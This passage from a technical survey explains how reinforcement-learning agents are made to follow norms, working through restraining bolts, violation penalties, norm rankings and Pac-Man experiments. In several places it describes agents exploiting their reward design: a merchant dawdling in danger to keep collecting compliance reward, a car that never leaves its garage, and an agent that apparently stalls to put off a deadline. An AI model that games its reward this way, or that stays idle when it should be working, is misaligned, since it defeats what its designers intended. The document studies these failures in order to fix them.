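counts as satisfied. The merchant has three policies to choose from. It can take only the ore, it can take both ore and wood, or it can stay in the dangerous area and keep trying in vain to escape. After 15 attempts the game ends with a penalty of 50. The values of these policies are

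Ore only: 50γ² + 100γ¹⁰ + r(1 + γ + … + γ⁹)

Ore and wood: 50γ² + 50γ⁴ + 200γ¹⁰ + r(1 + γ + … + γ⁹) − rγ⁴

Dawdling: r(1 + γ + … + γ¹⁴) − 50γ¹⁵

For the merchant to leave the tree alone, "ore only" must be worth more than "ore and wood". The difference between them is rγ⁴ − 50γ⁴ − 100γ¹⁰, which is positive if

r > 50 + 100γ⁶

With γ = 0.9, r must be more than 103.14. For the merchant to leave the dangerous area, "ore only" must also be worth more than dawdling, which pays for five extra steps of compliance. This requires

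r < (50γ² + 100γ¹⁰ + 50γ¹⁵) / (γ¹⁰ + γ¹¹ + γ¹² + γ¹³ + γ¹⁴)

or r below 59.99. No reward satisfies both conditions. The table shows the values for three choices of r, with the highest in bold.

| Reward r | Ore only | Ore and wood | Dawdling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 401.0 | **435.9** | 386.8 |
| 80 | 596.4 | 611.6 | **625.0** |
| 110 | 791.8 | 787.3 | **863.2** |

The merchant cuts the wood if the reward is below about 73.6 and dawdles if it is higher. Changing the discount factor might help, but Neufeld and colleagues point out that the designer may already have tuned it for the agent's main task.

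The value for "ore and wood" in this example assumes that the merchant loses r only at the step when it cuts the tree. But a formula that begins with "always" stays false after a violation, so under the original method the merchant would lose r at every later step too. The lower bound then falls from 103.14 to about 22, and any reward between 22 and 59.99 produces the intended behaviour. However, once the merchant had cut one tree, it would receive no further penalty for cutting others.

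De Giacomo and colleagues also allowed the bolt to give its reward only at the end of a game, which would remove the incentive to stall. This option has the same drawback, because a single violation forfeits the whole reward and later ones add no penalty.

### Penalties for violations

Neufeld and colleagues penalise violations instead of rewarding compliance. Their normative restraining bolt is a set of violation specifications, each pairing a penalty with a formula that becomes true when the agent breaks a norm. The agent receives no extra reward when it complies or when the norm does not apply. The idea follows the logician Alan Ross Anderson, who in 1958 reduced "p is obligatory" to the claim that failing to do p necessarily brings a sanction.

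In the example, the violation specification is ◇(tree ∧ extract), with a penalty of r. The penalty must still be above 103.14 for the merchant to leave the tree alone, but it no longer has an upper limit because dawdling is no longer worthwhile. With a penalty of 110, "ore only" is worth 75.4 points, "ore and wood" 70.9 and dawdling −10.3.

The violation specification is the negation of the compliance specification. Neufeld and colleagues distinguish three kinds of obligation, based on when the agent must fulfil them. The table gives the formula for each, with examples from the merchant game. The maintenance example is made up.

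| Norm | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate obligation: α whenever β holds | ◇(β ∧ ¬α) | Unload when bandits attack: ◇(danger ∧ attack ∧ ¬unload) |
| Maintenance obligation: once β holds, keep α true until δ | ◇(β ∧ (¬δ U ¬α)) | Once you have ore, stay out of danger until sunset: ◇(has ore ∧ (¬sundown U danger)) |
| Achievement obligation: once β holds, make α true before δ | ◇(β ∧ (¬α U δ)) | After starting from home, reach the market before sunset: ◇(home ∧ (¬market U sundown)) |
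| Permission: an exception to "α whenever β₁ holds" if β₂ also holds | ◇(¬α ∧ β₁ ∧ β₂) | You may cut wood if you have none: ◇(tree ∧ extract ∧ ¬has wood) |

These formulas settle details that a norm's wording may leave open. A merchant that reaches the market at the step when the sun sets is too late, because the market label was false at every earlier step. If the game ends before sunset, a merchant that never reached the market has not broken the norm, because the deadline never arrived.

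A permission carries a positive reward equal to the penalty it cancels. If the penalty for cutting wood is 100 points, an agent that cuts wood with permission loses 100 points and gains 100. The sum is zero only if a single norm forbids the act. If two norms forbade cutting wood, the designer would have to add a permission for each.

The formulas can refer to actions as well as states, because each automaton reads the agent's action along with the labels. "Extract" therefore refers to the act of extracting, and walking from a tree to a pile of wood is no longer a violation. But normative restraining bolts have no constitutive norms. The example in the table obliges the merchant to unload and doesn't mention negotiating, so the designer has to translate negotiating into unloading, which the supervisor does by reasoning. The advantage is that the agent needs no theorem prover during training,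 since a program can store each automaton as a table and look up its next state.

### Resetting the automata

A violation specification has the opposite problem to □¬danger. It starts with "eventually", so once it is true it stays true. After detecting one violation, an automaton would remain in its accepting state, impose the penalty at every later step even if the agent committed no further violations, and be unable to detect new ones. The merchant would have no reason to avoid a second dangerous area, because it would lose the same points whether it entered or not.

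Neufeld and colleagues therefore reset the automaton after each violation. For immediate and achievement obligations, it returns to its initial state. For a maintenance obligation, it returns to the state it was in just before the violation, because the obligation remains in force until its deadline. In the example above, a merchant that carries ore into danger before sunset receives a penalty at each step until it leaves.

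In the 2024 paper, the reset was an extra rule on top of the automaton. In 2025, Neufeld and colleagues built it into the definition of the enlarged state space, so that an automaton never occupies its accepting state. An immediate obligation then does not enlarge the state space, because its automaton has only one other state. The achievement obligation in the table needs two, one for when it is pending and one for when it is not, so it can double the size of the state space.

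### Three merchants

Neufeld and colleagues tested normative restraining bolts on the merchant game in 2024, training an agent for 5,000 games under each norm base. Without norms, the merchant took the route with the most resources and fought in the dangerous areas.

| Norm base | Violation or exception | Points | Behaviour after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pacifist | ◇danger | −5 | Unloads in the unavoidable dangerous area and avoids the other |
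| | ◇(danger ∧ attack ∧ ¬unload) | −120 | |
| Environmentally friendly | ◇(tree ∧ extract) | −100 | Cuts wood exactly once |
| | ◇(tree ∧ extract ∧ ¬has wood) | +100 | |
| Early | ◇(home ∧ (¬market U sundown)) | −50 | Takes a shorter, less profitable route and arrives before sunset |

The pacifist merchant now behaves as it did under the supervisor. In the unavoidable area it loses 5 points whatever it does, and another 120 if it fights. Neither a single compliance specification nor Neufeld's first compliance reward could capture this distinction.

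It is less clear why the merchant avoids the other area. Neufeld and colleagues attribute this to the ban on entering danger, but breaking the ban loses the merchant only 5 points, whereas bandits inside would make it lose either its goods or 120 points. The obligation to unload might therefore have been enough to keep it out. In the 2022 analysis, a merchant with only that obligation went through both areas. This suggests that the small penalty matters, but the two versions of the game differ in how the merchant collects resources. Training an agent without the 5-point penalty would show whether the penalty is needed.

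The experimenters also forced this merchant to keep moving towards the market. The test therefore shows how the merchant behaves once it has to go into danger, but not whether the penalties would have led it to stay at home, as the formula for full compliance did.

The environmentally friendly merchant shows that a permission can work as an exception without any reasoning about which rule defeats which. A penalty larger than the profit would, on its own, have stopped the merchant from cutting any wood. With the permission, the merchant takes the one load it is allowed and leaves the other trees standing.

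The early merchant solves the problem that neither the theorem prover nor policy fixes could. The penalty comes only at sunset, but the enlarged state records that the duty is still pending, so Q-learning can pass the penalty back to the fork where the merchant chose its route.

Each result comes from a single journey, and no test combined the three norm bases. Neufeld and colleagues found the penalties by trial and error. In this version of the method, the merchant has to retrain whenever a norm changes.

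## Ranking norms and calculating penalties

In 2025 Neufeld and colleagues made a merchant choose between two conflicting norms, which none of the three earlier merchants had to do. It must reach the market before sunset and stay out of dangerous areas, but the only road to the market runs through a dangerous area. If its only norm is to stay out of dangerous areas, the merchant circles near home until the game times out.

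With both norms in force, the merchant's behaviour depends on the size of the penalties. If the penalty for entering danger is too low, the merchant enters every dangerous area that offers a worthwhile reward, and if it is too high, the merchant stays at home and misses the deadline. With the 2024 method, the designer had to find the balance by trial and error.

Hand-set penalties can backfire, as they did for the network that Li and colleagues trained in NormGym. It gained 10 points for each advance towards its goal and lost 20 for each violation and 5 for each collision. These penalties raised the share of episodes in which it finished its task without a violation only from 6.7% to 8.0%, and it often just waited. (Their network also had to discover the rule for itself, so better penalties might not have been enough.)

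### Weighing one violation against another

Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, define a norm conflict as a case where two things are obligatory but cannot both happen. In standard deontic logic, a single such conflict makes everything obligatory. They avoid this problem by asking which available course of action is best, without changing the logic of obligation.

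Each norm is a temporal-logic formula with a weight w. At every step the agent either keeps the norm or suspends it. Suspending a norm freezes its automaton, so nothing in that step counts as a violation of it, but the agent incurs a penalty of w. A planner looks for the policy with the lowest expected total penalty, discounted by γ per step. After every move, the agent also recalculates which past suspensions would have given the lowest penalty.

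They tested this on a simulated vacuum-cleaning robot that shares two rooms with a person. The robot has up to four norms:

| Norm | Weight |
|---|---|
| Keep all rooms clean | 1 |
| Don't talk to people while they are speaking | 5 |
| Don't get damaged | 200 |
| Don't let people get injured | 40,000 |

The robot cannot satisfy even the cleaning norm alone, because the person keeps making messes and the robot has to recharge. A planner that maximised the probability of satisfying the formula would assign every policy a value of zero. With suspensions, the robot cleans as long as it can and suspends the norm while it recharges.

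In another scenario, vacuuming up a puddle would damage the robot, but the puddle evaporates in three steps. With γ = 0.99, the penalty for waiting is 1 + 0.99 + 0.9801 = 2.97 and the penalty for vacuuming is 200, so the robot waits. If there is broken glass instead, the person has a 12.5% chance of walking into it at each step. Leaving the glass for even one step therefore carries an expected penalty of at least 1 + 40,000 × 0.125 = 5,001, so the robot vacuums it up despite the damage.

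If the robot can warn the person, who may be on the phone, it has a third option. It can interrupt the call and then leave the glass there forever, which costs

5 × 0.99 × 0.8 + 1/(1 − 0.99) = 103.96

where 0.8 is the probability that the call is still going on. This is less than 200, so the robot gives the warning and never cleans up. But the result depends on the discount factor as much as on the weights. With γ = 0.995, the same option costs 204, and the robot should vacuum up the glass. Kasenberg and Scheutz concede that discounting the wrongness of future violations is debatable.

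Their planner requires the probability of every outcome, and the time and memory it uses grow exponentially with the number of norms. The designer also still has to choose the weights, and someone who knows only that safety matters more than tidiness has no obvious way to derive weights of 200 and 1 from that.

### From a ranking to a weight

The 2021 result that Neufeld used for weighted sums came from Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments*. In their example, garbage blocks an agent's path. The agent loses 10 points on an ethical scale if it throws the garbage at another agent, and gains 10 if it puts it in the bin. Only three policies can be best, depending on the weight w given to the ethical scale:

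| Policy | Expected game points | Expected ethical points | Best when w is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throw the garbage at the other agent | 4.67 | −10 | below 0.24 |
| Avoid hitting the other agent, but ignore the bin | 2.27 | 0 | 0.24 to 0.7 |
| Put the garbage in the bin | 0.59 | 2.4 | above 0.7 |

At w = 0.7, using the bin is worth 0.59 + 0.7 × 2.4 = 2.27, the same as ignoring it. Any higher weight makes the agent use the bin. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prove that a sufficient weight exists, assuming that the agent can behave ethically.

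Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values*, extended this to several values in a lexicographic ordering. Finite weights can express such a ranking because a finite game limits how much of the lower value an agent can gain. For two values, the proof takes every policy that does worse on the higher value and divides its gain on the lower value by its loss on the higher one. A weight on the higher value just above the largest of these ratios is enough.

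### Every policy that could be best

Calculating weights first requires knowing which policies are worth comparing. These make up the convex hull, which is the set of policies that are best for at least one choice of weights.

Barrett and Narayanan (2008), in *Learning All Optimal Policies with Multiple Criteria*, explain the idea with guinea pigs in a maze. Each guinea pig can reach one of four stashes, which contain the following amounts of hay and carrot:

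| Stash | Hay | Carrot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

A guinea pig that cares mostly about hay should go to stash 1, one that cares mostly about carrot to stash 2, and one with balanced tastes to stash 3. No weighting of the two foods makes stash 4 the best choice, so that strategy is not on the hull. Stash 4 offers more hay than stash 3 and more carrot than stash 1, so a weighted sum can miss some reasonable compromises. It doesn't miss the policies needed for a strict ranking, because they always lie on the hull.

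Their algorithm, convex hull value iteration, finds the hull for games that last many steps. Ordinary value iteration sweeps through the states and stores one number for each action, the best total reward found so far. The convex hull version stores a set of vectors, each with one entry per objective. To update an action, it

1. pools the vectors for all the actions available in the next state,
2. discards those that are not best for any weights,
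3. discounts the rest, averages them over the possible next states and adds the immediate rewards.

Barrett and Narayanan tested the method on a game that the merchant game is based on, in which an agent collects two resources and may lose them to enemies. Six policies were each best for some choice of weights, ranging from one that avoids both enemies to one that goes straight through them.

### Ordered normative restraining bolts

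An ordered normative restraining bolt consists of violation specifications and a ranking, without any penalties. Neufeld and colleagues make each norm a separate objective, with a reward of −1 for each violation and 0 otherwise. The game score is the last objective. If rᵢ is the penalty for norm i, the agent's total reward is

game points − r₁ × violations of norm 1 − … − r_N × violations of norm N

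This is the same reward as in the 2024 method, but keeping the counts separate makes it possible to calculate the penalties.

The goal is a prioritised compliance policy, which is defined by elimination. The first step keeps only the policies with the fewest expected violations of the top-ranked norm, with later violations discounted. The next step keeps those with the fewest violations of the second norm, and so on down the ranking. A policy must meet each criterion from every state. Of the policies that remain, a prioritised compliance policy is one with the highest game score.

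The program computes the part of the hull where all penalties are positive, picks out the prioritised policy π* and solves a linear program:

minimise r₁ + … + r_N

subject to value(π*) ≥ value(π) + ε for every other policy π on the hull

Here "value" is the expected total reward with the penalties included, and ε is a small positive margin. The penalties must also be positive.

Calculating penalties gives the agent a single reward, so it can use ordinary Q-learning and avoid the problem with ties that arises when an agent ranks its Q-values directly.

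### A hull with three policies

Suppose the merchant's hull contains the three policies below. The numbers are made up, and the violations are fractions because of discounting.

| Policy | Missed deadlines | Entries into danger | Game points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay near home | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Cross one dangerous area | 0 | 0.6 | 20 |
| Cross two dangerous areas | 0 | 1.0 | 40 |

The deadline ranks first, which rules out staying at home. The ban on danger ranks second, which favours crossing one area over crossing two. The penalties r₁ for missing the deadline and r₂ for entering danger must therefore make "cross one" the best policy. With a margin of 1, the conditions are

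20 − 0.6r₂ ≥ 40 − r₂ + 1, so r₂ ≥ 52.5

20 − 0.6r₂ ≥ −0.4r₁ + 1, so r₁ ≥ 1.5r₂ − 47.5

The smallest penalties that satisfy both are r₂ = 52.5 and r₁ = 31.25. The next table shows the results for these and other penalties, with the highest value in each row in bold.

| Deadline penalty | Danger penalty | Stay near home | Cross one | Cross two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31.25 | 40 | −12.5 | −4 | **0** |
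| 31.25 | 52.5 | −12.5 | **−11.5** | −12.5 |
| 31.25 | 80 | **−12.5** | −28 | −40 |
| 80 | 80 | −32 | **−28** | −40 |

The deadline norm ranks higher but has the smaller penalty because the two penalties must outweigh different amounts. The danger penalty has to cancel the 20 extra points from the second dangerous area, which involves only 0.4 extra violations, so the penalty per violation must be more than 50. The deadline penalty has to be large enough to make the merchant go through the first dangerous area, but the 20 points from that trip already offset most of the danger penalty.

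In the third row, raising only the danger penalty makes the merchant stay at home and miss the deadline. A designer who raised it as a precaution against danger would therefore undermine the deadline norm, which ranks higher.

The example also shows why Neufeld and colleagues changed the linear program they took from Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues. The original program minimised the value of the chosen policy. "Cross one" has to break the ban on danger, so its value falls as the danger penalty rises, and the original program would raise the penalties without limit. Neufeld and colleagues avoid this by minimising the sum of the penalties instead.

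This problem does not arise in the 2023 paper's own example, a self-driving car for which safety ranks above comfort and comfort above reaching its destination. The best policy avoids every pedestrian and bumpy patch, which lowers the car's own score from 10 to 6. The program gave safety a weight of 0.55 and comfort 0.75, so here too the higher-ranked value got the smaller weight. But the chosen policy incurs no penalties and is worth 6 whatever the weights are, so these weights were one of many equally good solutions. In *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2026), the car's behaviour changes with the order of the values.

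### What the theorems guarantee

Without a ranking, Neufeld and colleagues can guarantee compliance only if the norms never conflict. If every state has an action that is best for all the norms at once, some policy minimises each norm's discounted violations. This condition fails at the edge of the first dangerous area, where the deadline requires the merchant to enter but the ban forbids it.

A ranking makes this condition unnecessary. They prove that a prioritised policy always exists and that every policy optimal under the calculated penalties is prioritised.

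The second proof sets the margin ε to zero, which is too weak. In the toy example, this would allow penalties of 25 and 50, which make all three policies worth −10, so an optimal agent might still stay at home. The linear program requires a positive margin, so its penalties don't have this problem.

To save time, the program compares the policies only from the game's starting state, so the guarantee doesn't cover a merchant that starts elsewhere on the map. Like Neufeld's earlier proofs, the guarantee also applies only to the best possible policy.

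The 2023 proof that suitable weights exist for more than two objectives has a gap. The proof first finds weights that select the right policy for the lower objectives alone, then treats their weighted sum as one objective. In the toy example, the lower objectives are avoiding danger and scoring points, and the right policy for those two is to stay at home. A danger penalty of 41 is enough to select it, since staying at home is worth 0, crossing one area −4.6 and crossing two −1. But once the deadline rules out staying at home, this penalty wrongly selects crossing two areas. The proof works if the weights rank all the policies correctly instead of only selecting the best one. Such weights exist because there are finitely many policies, so the theorem still holds.

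### Three tests with the merchant

In the first test, the deadline ranked above the ban on entering dangerous areas. The program calculated a penalty of 15.5 for missing the deadline and 57.5 for entering a dangerous area. After 10,000 training games, the merchant crossed the first dangerous area, avoided the second and reached the market before sunset. It gave up the extra resources on the more dangerous route.

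Neufeld and colleagues don't explain why the deadline needs a so much smaller penalty, but the reasons in the toy example probably apply. The norm's wording may also contribute, because after dark its violation specification becomes true again at every step the merchant spends at home. A merchant that keeps passing through home could incur the penalty several times, so a smaller penalty would be enough.

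The second test combined the ban on danger with the contrary-to-duty obligation to unload when bandits attack. Robohub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025) gives a similar pair of norms for drivers. They should keep 10 metres from the cars in front and behind, but if the car behind gets closer, they should slow down to leave more room in front. As in 2024, the merchant had to keep moving towards the market, unloaded in the first dangerous area and avoided the second. The ranking made no difference, because the merchant can obey both norms by avoiding the second area and can still obey the obligation to unload in the first.

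The calculated penalties were 2.9 for entering danger and 67.7 for failing to unload. Neufeld and colleagues had set them to 5 and 120 by hand in 2024. If the rewards and the map were the same, the hand-set penalties were almost twice as large as necessary. The calculation is also some evidence that the small danger penalty had an effect in the earlier test, because the program would have reduced it to almost nothing if the ban on entering danger had needed no penalty of its own. However, the program minimises the sum of the penalties, so a somewhat larger penalty for failing to unload might have worked instead.

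The same ban needed a penalty of 57.5 in the first test and 2.9 in the second. A merchant that enters a dangerous area in the second test must already either give up its goods or lose 67.7 points, so a small extra penalty is enough to enforce the ban. Because a calculated penalty depends on the other norms, the map and the market prices, it does not measure how serious a violation is, and the designer has to recalculate it when any of those change.

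### Switching norms on and off

In the third test, the merchant must not cut wood, but after 15 steps it may cut some if it has none. The penalty for cutting wood was 88.1. The merchant passed the first tree without cutting it, cut wood from the second after the permission took effect, and then obeyed the ban again.

The agent did not have to retrain when the permission began. It stores a separate Q-value for each norm and chooses the action with the highest

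Q(s, a) + Σ rᵢ f(i, t) Qᵢ(s, a)

where Q estimates future game points, Qᵢ estimates future violations of norm i as a negative number, and f(i, t) is 1 if norm i is in force at time t and 0 if not. Setting f to 0 removes a norm from the decision. The designer may then have to solve the linear program again for the remaining norms, but doesn't have to recompute the hull.

The theorems do not establish that the policy is still optimal after a switch, and there is reason to doubt it. Suppose a ban has kept the merchant out of a profitable area three steps away. If the agent learned to estimate future points while obeying the ban, its estimates are based on the merchant turning back at the edge. Once the ban is lifted, the agent will send the merchant in from the edge, but from three steps away it will see no benefit in walking there. The test with the trees would not reveal this problem if the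 second tree was on the merchant's route anyway.

The convex hull offers a more reliable way to switch. Barrett and Narayanan designed their algorithm so that an agent could change its weights at any time and immediately have the best policy for the new ones. The agent would have to store the whole hull for every state and action to do this, whereas the merchant stores only one Q-value per objective.

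### The cost of calculating penalties

Calculating the two penalties for the first test took about 2.5 hours on one processor core and used up to 256 GB of memory. Neufeld and colleagues did the rest of their computing on a machine with 16 GB. They describe the calculations for the other two tests as fairly trivial.

Almost all the computation goes into finding the hull. In the worst case, every possible policy is on the hull, and the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states. Each norm adds an objective, and its automaton can multiply the number of states. Ignoring negative penalties and leaving out combinations of states that can never occur both make the hull smaller.

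Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2023) measured computation time on artificial grids with one dimension per objective. The table shows the average times for grids seven cells wide in every dimension.

| Objectives | States | Time to compute the hull |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2,401 | 5.8 s |
| 5 | 16,807 | 48.8 s |
| 6 | 117,649 | 696 s |
| 7 | 823,543 | 17,272 s (4.8 hours) |

Choosing the best policy and solving the linear program took about a hundredth of a second, even with seven objectives. The designer can therefore re-rank the same norms quickly, because the hull does not change. Adding a new norm gives the hull another dimension, so the designer has to recompute it.

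The calculation also requires the probability of every outcome, although the merchant learns without a model. Anyone who has computed the hull already has the prioritised policy, so in principle the merchant doesn't need to be trained. Separating the calculation from the learning makes more sense in the setting Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues have in mind, where one person designs the incentives and a separate agent learns from them.

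Neufeld and colleagues call the cost "steep" and suggest looking for other ways to handle several objectives. In their 2026 work, they adapt restraining bolts to neural networks and find penalties by search instead.

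## Norms in deep reinforcement learning

A Pac-Man maze has too many states for a table of Q-values even without norms, and norms that depend on the past add more. Ten duties with deadlines, each either pending or not, would multiply the number of states by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Computing the convex hull, which Neufeld and colleagues needed for their exact penalties in 2025, would be even harder. In 2026 they therefore replaced the table with a neural network and the exact calculation with a search.

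### What the network receives

In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network estimates values or chooses actions, so what the agent learns in one situation carries over to similar ones. In the main version of the study, the network receives 83 numbers that describe the game, including the score and the positions of the ghosts and the nearest food. It also receives one number for each state of each norm's automaton, set to 1 for the current state and 0 for the others. For a duty to eat a ghost by a deadline, these numbers could be (1, 0) while the duty is pending and (0, 1) once Pac-Man has eaten one. Ten such duties add only 20 inputs, though the agent still has to learn what to do in different combinations of their states.

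In another version, the network takes the screen image as input. The program converts each image to greyscale, shrinks it to a third of its height and width, and stacks two consecutive frames so that the network can detect movement. Three convolutional layers extract visual features from the frames, and the program adds the automaton states to these features before the final layers. The network needs the automaton states because a picture of the maze doesn't show whether Pac-Man has already eaten a ghost.

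The reward is the game score minus a penalty for each violation, as in the earlier restraining bolts. Since the norms affect only the inputs and the reward, Neufeld and colleagues could use standard learning algorithms. But they gave up the separate Q-value for each norm, which had let them switch norms on and off after training the merchant.

One of the two algorithms they used, a deep Q-network (DQN), estimates a Q-value for each action and updates its estimates in much the same way as tabular Q-learning. It stores recent moves and trains on random samples of them, because consecutive moves are so similar that learning from them in order makes training unstable.

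Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) instead learns how likely the agent should be to take each action. It raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected, but limits how far the policy can move in one round of training. If the limit is 20% and Pac-Man goes north with a probability of 0.30, raising that probability above 0.36 in this round does not improve the training objective any further.

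### The car that never leaves the garage

A strict ranking of norms causes trouble when every useful action carries some risk. Neufeld and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose highest norm is to avoid collisions. The car never leaves the garage because every trip carries some risk of a collision, however small. Neufeld's earlier Pac-Man also stood still under a lexicographic ordering.

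Moral philosophers know this problem too. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, considers three ways in which a strict ranking could deal with risk, and finds fault with each:

- It could forbid any action that might break the higher norm. A court that must never punish the innocent could then never convict anyone, because guilt is never completely certain.
- It could forbid only actions that are certain to break the norm. Almost nothing is certain, so the norm would almost never apply.
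- It could set a threshold, such as a 1% risk. Two trips with a risk of 0.9% each would both be acceptable, but making both carries a risk of about 1.8%, which is over the threshold.

Schiehl's tolerance, which treats moves with nearly equal expected violations as tied, works like a threshold and has the same weakness. An agent can make many moves that are each within the tolerance but together carry a substantial risk. Philosophers haven't settled whether strict priorities can give satisfactory guidance in risky situations, but *Moral priorities under risk* (2020) argues that they can.

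### A softer ranking

Neufeld and colleagues propose to score each trained policy with a formula and choose the policy with the highest score:

ζ = average game score / maximum game score + Σ b^w(i) × (1 − average violations of norm i / maximum violations of norm i)

Here w(i) is the rank of norm i. More important norms have higher ranks, and two norms can share a rank. The number b, which is at least 1, sets how much more each rank counts than the one below it. A result that Sherali and Soyster published in 1983 implies that a large enough b gives the same policy as a strict ranking. Neufeld and colleagues deliberately choose a smaller b.

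In an invented example, the car has two possible policies. Staying in the garage earns nothing and never causes a collision. Driving earns 90% of the maximum score and has a 1% chance of a collision, with at most one collision per trip. The only norm is a ban on collisions, which has rank 1.

| Policy | ζ with b = 10 | ζ with b = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the garage | 0 + 10 × 1 = 10 | 0 + 100 × 1 = 100 |
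| Drive | 0.9 + 10 × 0.99 = **10.8** | 0.9 + 100 × 0.99 = 99.9 |

The car drives if b is below 90 and stays in the garage if b is above 90. If the chance of a collision were one in a million, the car would drive at any b below 900,000.

The norm still matters when b is small. The game score can add at most 1 to ζ, so a policy that collides on every trip scores at most 1, far below the garage's 10. Maximizing ζ therefore never justifies a certain collision, however many points it would earn, but it does justify a small risk of one when enough points are at stake.

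How much a violation of one norm counts relative to another depends on more than b, because the formula divides each violation count by its maximum. Suppose b is 10, a deadline has rank 2 and a ban on eating orange ghosts has rank 1. Pac-Man can miss the deadline at most once per game, which lowers ζ by 100. It can eat at most two orange ghosts, and each lowers ζ by 5. One missed deadline therefore counts as much as eating 20 orange ghosts, which someone who chose b = 10 might not expect.

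When Neufeld and colleagues varied b for a pair of norms like this, higher values only slightly improved compliance with the deadline and led to many more violations of the ban. This supports their case for a softer ranking, at least in Pac-Man, where the agent cannot comply perfectly with the higher-ranked norm.

The formula only compares finished policies. During training, the agent learns from the game score and the penalties, which can teach a car to stay in the garage even when no policies are ranked. The penalised networks that Li and colleagues trained waited on about 55% of their steps, and in about a fifth of the test episodes they waited the whole time.

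### Searching for penalties

Neufeld and colleagues ran 100 trials for each set of norms to find penalties that lead to a good policy. In each trial, an optimisation program picked penalties between 50 and 5,000 points, concentrating on values close to those that had done well in earlier trials. The team then trained five agents with these penalties, tested each over 1,000 games and calculated ζ with b = 10.

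For a simple ban on eating ghosts, the search selected a penalty of 1,637 points, about eight times what a ghost is worth. The exact number hardly matters, because beyond a certain point larger penalties had little effect on violations or the score. The size of the penalty mattered more when two norms conflicted, because a very large penalty for eating ghosts made Pac-Man more likely to miss the deadline for eating one.

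As a check, they also searched for penalties in the merchant game. These penalties differed from those of the exact calculation, which is designed to find the smallest ones that work, but the merchant learned the same policy with either set.

The search needs no model of the game, but it takes a lot of computation. Training one agent for 20 million steps takes about five hours on one processor core, so training 500 agents takes about 2,500 core-hours. The exact calculation for the merchant took 2.5 hours, but the merchant's game is far smaller.

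### Six norm bases

The six norm bases combine four norms:

| Norm base | What Pac-Man must do |
|---|---|
| Vegan | Eat no ghosts |
| Vegetarian | Eat no ghosts, except that it may eat blue ones |
| Hungry | Eat a ghost before the score reaches 100 |
| Hungry vegan | Eat a ghost before the score reaches 100, and eat no ghosts |
| Hungry vegetarian | Eat a ghost before the score reaches 100, and eat only blue ones |
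| Hungry penalty vegan | The same as hungry vegan, but stop for a turn if it eats a ghost |

"Hungry" here refers to an obligation to eat a ghost early, whereas the "hungry" policy in the supervisor experiments hunted ghosts for points. The obligation takes priority over the ban when the two norms conflict.

After the search, Neufeld and colleagues trained 20 new agents for each row of the next table and tested each agent over 10,000 games. They did this because the best result in a search is partly luck, so reporting it would overstate performance. For each norm base, they had searched for penalties with whichever algorithm did better in preliminary runs, then used the same penalties for the other algorithm.

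| Norm base | Algorithm | Missed deadlines per game | Forbidden ghosts eaten per game | Games won | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | DQN | 0.647 | 3.712 (all ghosts) | 84.2% | 1490 |
| None | PPO | 0.727 | 3.644 (all ghosts) | 85.2% | 1498 |
| Vegan | DQN | – | 0.009 | 93.1% | 869 |
| Vegan | PPO | – | 0.005 | 89.2% | 839 |
| Vegetarian | DQN | – | 0.053 | 89.9% | 1214 |
| Vegetarian | PPO | – | 0.024 | 87.7% | 963 |
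| Hungry | DQN | 0.121 | – | 82.4% | 1438 |
| Hungry | PPO | 0.056 | – | 83.2% | 1441 |
| Hungry vegan | DQN | 0.406 | 0.093 | 18.1% | 44 |
| Hungry vegan | PPO | 0.036 | 1.032 | 81.7% | 909 |
| Hungry vegetarian | DQN | 0.173 | 0.206 | 89.4% | 1223 |
| Hungry vegetarian | PPO | 0.048 | 0.400 | 86.4% | 1194 |
| Hungry penalty vegan | DQN | 0.119 | 0.860 | 77.4% | 856 |
| Hungry penalty vegan | PPO | 0.033 | 1.099 | 90.0% | 1030 |

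Without norms, the agents ate about 3.7 of the four ghosts they could eat in a game. Under the vegan norm, this fell below 0.01, with no filter to stop them during play. The DQN agent also won more often. Its average score fell by 621 points, less than the drop of about 740 expected from eating 3.7 fewer ghosts, and the extra wins explain most of the difference.

Under the vegetarian norm, the DQN agent ate 1.90 blue ghosts per game, close to the maximum of two, while the PPO agent ate only 0.73. This explains nearly all of the 250-point gap between them. Neufeld and colleagues think the features made it hard for PPO to tell the ghosts apart. An agent that can't distinguish them has to avoid most of the ghosts it is allowed to eat in order to obey the ban.

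The PPO agent may have had the same difficulty under the hungry vegetarian norms. These norms don't conflict, because eating a blue ghost early satisfies both, but the agent still ate an orange ghost once every two or three games.

The hungry vegetarian results also show that the search can fail to find better penalties. With an alternative set, the DQN agent missed 0.078 deadlines and ate 0.052 orange ghosts per game, both less than half the rates with the penalties the search selected. Its ζ with b = 10 rose from about 92 to about 103.

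### A ghost early, or none at all

The hungry vegan norms conflict directly once Pac-Man scores 100 points. By then it has either eaten a ghost, which breaks the ban, or missed the deadline. Since the deadline ranks higher, the best it can do in a normal game is to eat exactly one ghost in time.

The PPO agent came close to this. It missed the deadline in about 4% of games, ate 1.03 ghosts per game and won 81.67% of the time, not far below the agent without norms. It ate more than one ghost in 5.6% of games. In 1.6% of games, it broke both norms by missing the deadline and eating a ghost anyway.

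The DQN agent won only 18.09% of its games. It missed the deadline in about 41% of them and ate at least one ghost in at most 9%, so it did neither in at least half, and its score in those games can't have reached 100. The deadline depends on points, so Pac-Man can put it off indefinitely by not scoring, whereas the merchant couldn't delay the sunset. We can't tell from the averages whether the DQN agent learned to stall or died early, but the norm as written gives it a reason to stall.

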